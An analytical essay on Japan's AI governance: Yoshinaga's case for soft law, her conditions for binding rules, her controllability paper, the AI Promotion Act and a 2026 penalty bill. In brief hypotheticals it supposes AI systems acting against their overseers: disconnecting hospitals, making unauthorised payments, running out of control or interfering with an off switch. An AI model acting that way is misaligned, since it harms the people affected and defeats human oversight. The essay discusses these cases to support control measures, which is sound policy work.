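In the essay, Yoshinaga wrote that neither hard nor soft law is necessarily better, and that each country should choose according to its economy, culture, existing laws and way of doing business. She listed Britain, Israel and Singapore as countries that, like Japan, relied mainly on soft law or existing rules. At the time, only the EU had a comprehensive binding law on AI, though South Korea, Canada and Brazil were discussing bills.

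She also thought the choice mattered less than people supposed, because the two approaches were becoming more alike. Every country endorses principles such as safety, fairness and transparency, and international bodies are writing common technical standards. She expected the new AI safety institutes, which study how to test models, to also bring national rules closer together.

The findings of Schwab and colleagues support half of this. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments do tend to address the same subjects. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and differences between jurisdictions can decide whether a rule applies at all. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. South Korea, which passed its own AI law after the study, sets a threshold ten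 times higher and adds two further conditions. A model between the two thresholds would normally face extra duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

Yoshinaga argues that countries differ too much in their legal traditions and technical progress to accept binding global rules, so they can realistically agree only on principles. Her main example is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in May 2023 while it chaired the G7 group of wealthy democracies. By December, the group had adopted a framework with eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Yoshinaga calls it the first international framework to combine the two.

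In May 2024, Japan set up a Friends Group to widen participation beyond the G7. It had 53 member countries and regions that June, including the EU, and 58 by October 2025. Its membership is a fair sign that governments find the principles acceptable, which is all she claims for them. It doesn't show that developers follow the code. The domestic pressures she relies on in Japan, such as companies feeling bound by the results of ministry committees they sit on, have no clear equivalent between countries.

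She hopes for "incremental convergence", in which countries keep their own laws but gradually bring them closer through shared principles and by learning from one another. Ichikawa gives a more strategic reason for Japan to want this. According to the CSIS paper, Japan cannot set standards through market power as the United States can, or spread its rules abroad as the EU does, so it tries to get everyone to agree on a common core.

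Yoshinaga wrote in the essay that the countries ahead in AI technology will control the rules, and that those unable to compete will have other countries' rules forced on them. That leaves countries less freedom to choose the rules that suit them than she suggests. Japanese companies that sell AI in the EU already have to follow the EU's law, whatever Japan decides.

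## When does she think AI needs binding law?

Yoshinaga does not expect Japan to rely on guidelines forever. In her 2024 essay and 2025 commentary, she named circumstances in which the government would or might have to pass binding rules. In November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would put binding duties on providers of highly capable AI, for reasons that partly match hers.

### Her conditions

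In the essay for Keio's magazine, Yoshinaga listed four situations that call for regulation:

- The military uses AI.
- The government uses AI.
- AI moves to "the next step", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- Companies stop following the AI Guidelines for Business and do as they please, and people or society suffer real harm.

Yoshinaga doesn't explain why military and government uses of AI need binding law. One likely reason is that her case for soft law rests on companies' fear of losing public trust, and an army doesn't depend on customers. She points out that people can convert civilian AI to military use. That would make a law on military AI hard to write, since a bank and an army could use the same model.

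Japan has so far handled the government's own use of generative AI with guidelines. In her commentary, Yoshinaga wrote approvingly of the Digital Agency's 2025 procurement guideline and did not call for a law to back it. It is unclear whether she thinks the guideline is enough or has changed her mind about needing a law.

By November 2025 she had a single, more general condition. She wrote that Japan's model "rests on the premise of trust and voluntary compliance", and that the government "may need to take further steps", including stronger regulation, if soft law cannot secure responsible development and use.

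This condition is easier to meet than her 2024 condition about companies, because it doesn't require actual harm. That is an improvement for AI that could do serious damage in a single incident, since waiting for harm would mean acting too late. But "may need" is weaker than "unavoidable", the word she used in 2024. She also gives no test for whether soft law has failed, and the government would struggle to tell without figures on how many companies follow the guidelines.

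She also does not set out what a binding law should contain. She came closest in the 2024 essay, which describes the duties the EU places on providers of the riskiest general-purpose models. These providers must evaluate their models, test them with simulated attacks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. She called these rules a useful reference for Japan.

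Her AGI condition depends on what AGI means, and she has used the term in two ways. In the essay, AGI is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, and ChatGPT is a step towards it. In her later paper on controllability, it is AI with significantly higher autonomy than current systems. A system could meet either definition without the other. For example, one that could answer questions on any subject but did nothing until asked would meet only the first. The later definition also shifts as current systems become more autonomous, so a legislature would have to fix a date or a measure of autonomy to use it.

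### The case for controllability

In *Controllability as a Core Principle for AGI Governance and Safety*, a ten-page paper in a Springer volume on AI and robotics, Yoshinaga argues for putting controllability first, meaning the ability of humans to direct, limit or stop an AI system. In the abstract, which Keio University reproduces in its database, she calls the research "preliminary" and offers it as a basis for discussion at a conference session.

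Yoshinaga starts from three principles found in most AI guidelines: transparency, explainability and accountability. Transparency means that people can find out how a system works and where a company uses it, explainability that someone can give the reasons for a particular result, and accountability that someone answers for it. She thinks these are not enough once AI learns and decides independently and is too complex for people to understand fully. She argues that controllability should then be the main concern, especially in healthcare, finance, infrastructure and robotics. If an AI system running part of a power grid starts disconnecting hospitals, the operators need to stop it before they find out why.

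She names six technical approaches in the abstract but does not define them there. In their usual senses, they are:

- Control by design: engineers build limits in from the start, for example by giving a system no access to accounts it doesn't need.
- Fail-safes and redundancy: a fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when something goes wrong, much as a lift's brakes grip if the cable breaks. Redundancy adds backups, so that one broken part does not leave the operators without control.
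- Formal verification: engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a precise specification.
- Adversarial testing: testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.
- Adaptive ethical constraints: limits on the system's behaviour adjust to the situation. This is the vaguest item on the list.
- Sandboxing: the system runs in a closed environment, where its mistakes can't reach real customers or machines.

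Her institutional measures concern the organisation around the system. A business continuity plan sets out how a hospital or bank would keep working if its AI were switched off. Staff monitor the system continuously after its release, and an ethics board advises on whether and how to use it. In a multi-layered audit, several groups, such as the company's own staff and an outside firm, check the system separately.

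Stopping a machine often takes much less understanding than explaining it. A factory worker can press the emergency stop on a robot arm without knowing why the arm swung the wrong way. To that extent, Yoshinaga is right that people can control a machine even when they can't explain what it did.

However, several of her measures require people to understand the AI system well. Before engineers can verify a program, they have to write down exactly what it must never do. They can do this for a small piece of software that limits an AI system's permissions, but it is far harder for a large neural network, and a rule like "never harm a patient" has no agreed mathematical form. Testers may miss faults they did not think to look for, and auditors need records they can interpret. If AGI is too complex for transparency to work, these measures will also work less well.

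An off switch is useful only if someone knows when to press it. If a system slowly begins to treat one group of loan applicants unfairly, the problem isn't obvious until someone examines its decisions, which requires transparency. The system must also be unable to interfere with the switch, and the organisation must be able to operate without the system. A hospital that can't function without its AI will hesitate to turn it off, so the continuity plan may be the most practical item on her list.

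Yoshinaga describes advanced systems as too complex for humans to fully understand or control. This also creates a difficulty, because if people cannot control AGI, a principle of controllability is impossible to meet. She probably means that people cannot fully control such systems but can still limit what they can do and cut them off. On that reading, her argument supports keeping them out of any job where nobody could safely stop them, though she does not go that far in the abstract.

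A framework in Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) uses some of the same tools without ranking control above transparency. Companies put its thirty-seven principles into practice with controls such as a kill switch for AI agents, sandboxing, and limits on how fast and how widely an agent can act. One control can serve several principles. This approach suits the tools better than a ranking does, since many of them depend on transparency. But with thirty-seven principles, a company has little idea where to start, while Yoshinaga at least tells it what to do first.

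### An old Japanese principle

Controllability was a Japanese policy long before Yoshinaga wrote about it. In April 2016, when Japan chaired the G7, it proposed eight principles for AI research and development to the group's technology ministers: controllability, transparency, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Sanae Takaichi, who proposed them as communications minister, was prime minister by the time Yoshinaga described this in her commentary.

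MIC kept the principle in its 2017 AI R&D Guidelines, asking developers to "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems". In 2019, the Cabinet Office left the principle out of its seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which became the basis for the AI Guidelines for Business.

Yoshinaga suggested in 2025 that "it may be worth reviving" the principle as AI becomes more autonomous. This is a modest proposal, since MIC only asked developers to pay attention, and reviving its wording unchanged would add another non-binding sentence. Within five months, MIC and METI added advice on human control of AI agents to their guidelines, though nothing connects this to her commentary. In the paper's abstract, she also calls for regulatory measures but doesn't specify which of her technical and institutional measures should become law.

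### What the AI Promotion Act allows

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, the government wanted to address Japan's slow development and use of AI and the public's anxiety about it. The Act created a strategy headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister, and provides for a national AI plan.

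The Act requires businesses to cooperate with government measures. The government can collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and respond with guidance or advice. Suppose a company's AI agent starts making payments that no customer authorised. Officials can ask the company what happened and advise it to fix the fault, but the Act sets no penalty if the company doesn't reply.

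The lack of penalties was deliberate. In December 2024, the expert group whose work led to the Act warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation. According to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press (2024), the group wanted legal regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. It still wanted a legal basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information. It also advised the government to keep studying rules for future risks, according to MIC's *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, a summary of the group's interim report.

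Like Yoshinaga in 2025, the group would start with voluntary action and turn to binding rules where it fails. In her commentary, she wrote that the Act "currently" had no penalties, wording that left room for that to change.

### The 2026 amendment

The change may come soon. Jiji Press (2026) reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties to the Act and strengthen the state's powers. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks. The news agency attributes the bill to attackers' increasing use of AI and the state's weak authority under the present Act.

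A working group had published a more detailed outline on 18 November. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *AI法見直しの骨子案*, reports that the outline covers AI that could play a central part in causing serious harm. The group was concerned about cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, and AI that behaves unexpectedly. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and Japan's AI Safety Institute would get a larger role. The group had not yet decided how capable an AI system must be to fall under the rules.

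If a provider neglected safety, the government would first demand a report or tell it to act, and could penalise it only if it refused. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, puts the maximum penalty at 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals. He expects the government to submit the bill to parliament in 2027. The figures come from a small technology news site and could change before then.

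The government's reasons only partly match Yoshinaga's conditions. The working group worried about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, not about how the army or the ministries use it. The group's concern about AI behaving unexpectedly is closer to her AGI condition and to her paper. ITHome, a Chinese technology site summarising a Kyodo News report, also lists AI running out of control among the threats behind the bill.

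Cyberattacks are a different problem because an AI system that helps a criminal break into a bank may be under human control, doing exactly what the criminal asked. Controllability would help only if it meant that the provider could refuse the request or cut the user off.

The closest match is with her 2025 condition. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the working group noted that some businesses had not cooperated when the government made inquiries under the Act. It did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. This is evidence that voluntary cooperation has sometimes failed, but it does not show that companies ignore the AI Guidelines for Business. A company might refuse to answer officials to protect trade secrets and still test its models carefully.

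The bill would also keep most of the system she defends. The working group thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and wanted existing laws and guidelines to keep covering everything else. Unlike the sector laws in her hybrid model, the new duties would apply based on what an AI system can do, not which industry uses it. The duty to report serious harm resembles one of the EU rules she recommended as a reference in 2024. Both of her pieces predate the bill, so they don't show whether she supports it.

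### Does her argument cover foreign providers?

According to Jiji Press, the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Both are American, but Yoshinaga's explanation of why companies comply is mostly about Japanese ones. She addresses foreign companies in only one sentence of the commentary, writing that if they ignore guidelines, this "could lead to operational restrictions or tighter oversight".

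When she wrote this, the AI Promotion Act did little to back up the threat because it relied on inquiries and advice. The government's procurement rules also wouldn't matter much to a company that mainly sells chatbot subscriptions to the public. The bill shows that tighter oversight was a real possibility, but it also suggests that the possibility alone was not enough to make every company cooperate. The uncooperative companies may have been Japanese, though.

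Foreign providers now take part in Japanese rulemaking. The working group heard from six companies on 11 November, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the companies disagreed about what the rules should be, so taking part may not commit them to the result in the way Yoshinaga would expect. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts by developers "insufficient" and supported government oversight of the most advanced models. Google asked the government not to impose any duties before a model is released, and wanted incident reports mainly for cases that had caused serious harm in Japan.

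SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, warned that companies taking precautions in Japan would bear an unfair share of the burden if the rules did not cover services from abroad. Soft law has the same problem if Japanese companies follow guidelines to protect their reputations and foreign rivals do not.

The bill would cover any sufficiently capable service that people in Japan use "to a certain extent", wherever the provider is based. The working group also thought the main duties should fall on the original provider, and was wary of imposing them on every company that builds a product on its model. A Japanese company that adds a foreign model to its customer service software might therefore have few new duties, while the model's provider would have to meet the main duties in full.

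Enforcing them may be harder. Even if the rules cover American model makers, Japan will still have to work out how to protect its users in practice, according to ITHome's summary of an earlier Kyodo report. The fine that Faisal reports would be trivial for a company like Google, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. But Faisal adds that the Japanese government could publicly name companies that defy it, which might matter more to a large foreign provider than the fine. If so, the binding law would depend partly on the same fear of reputational damage that Yoshinaga credits for the success of soft law.
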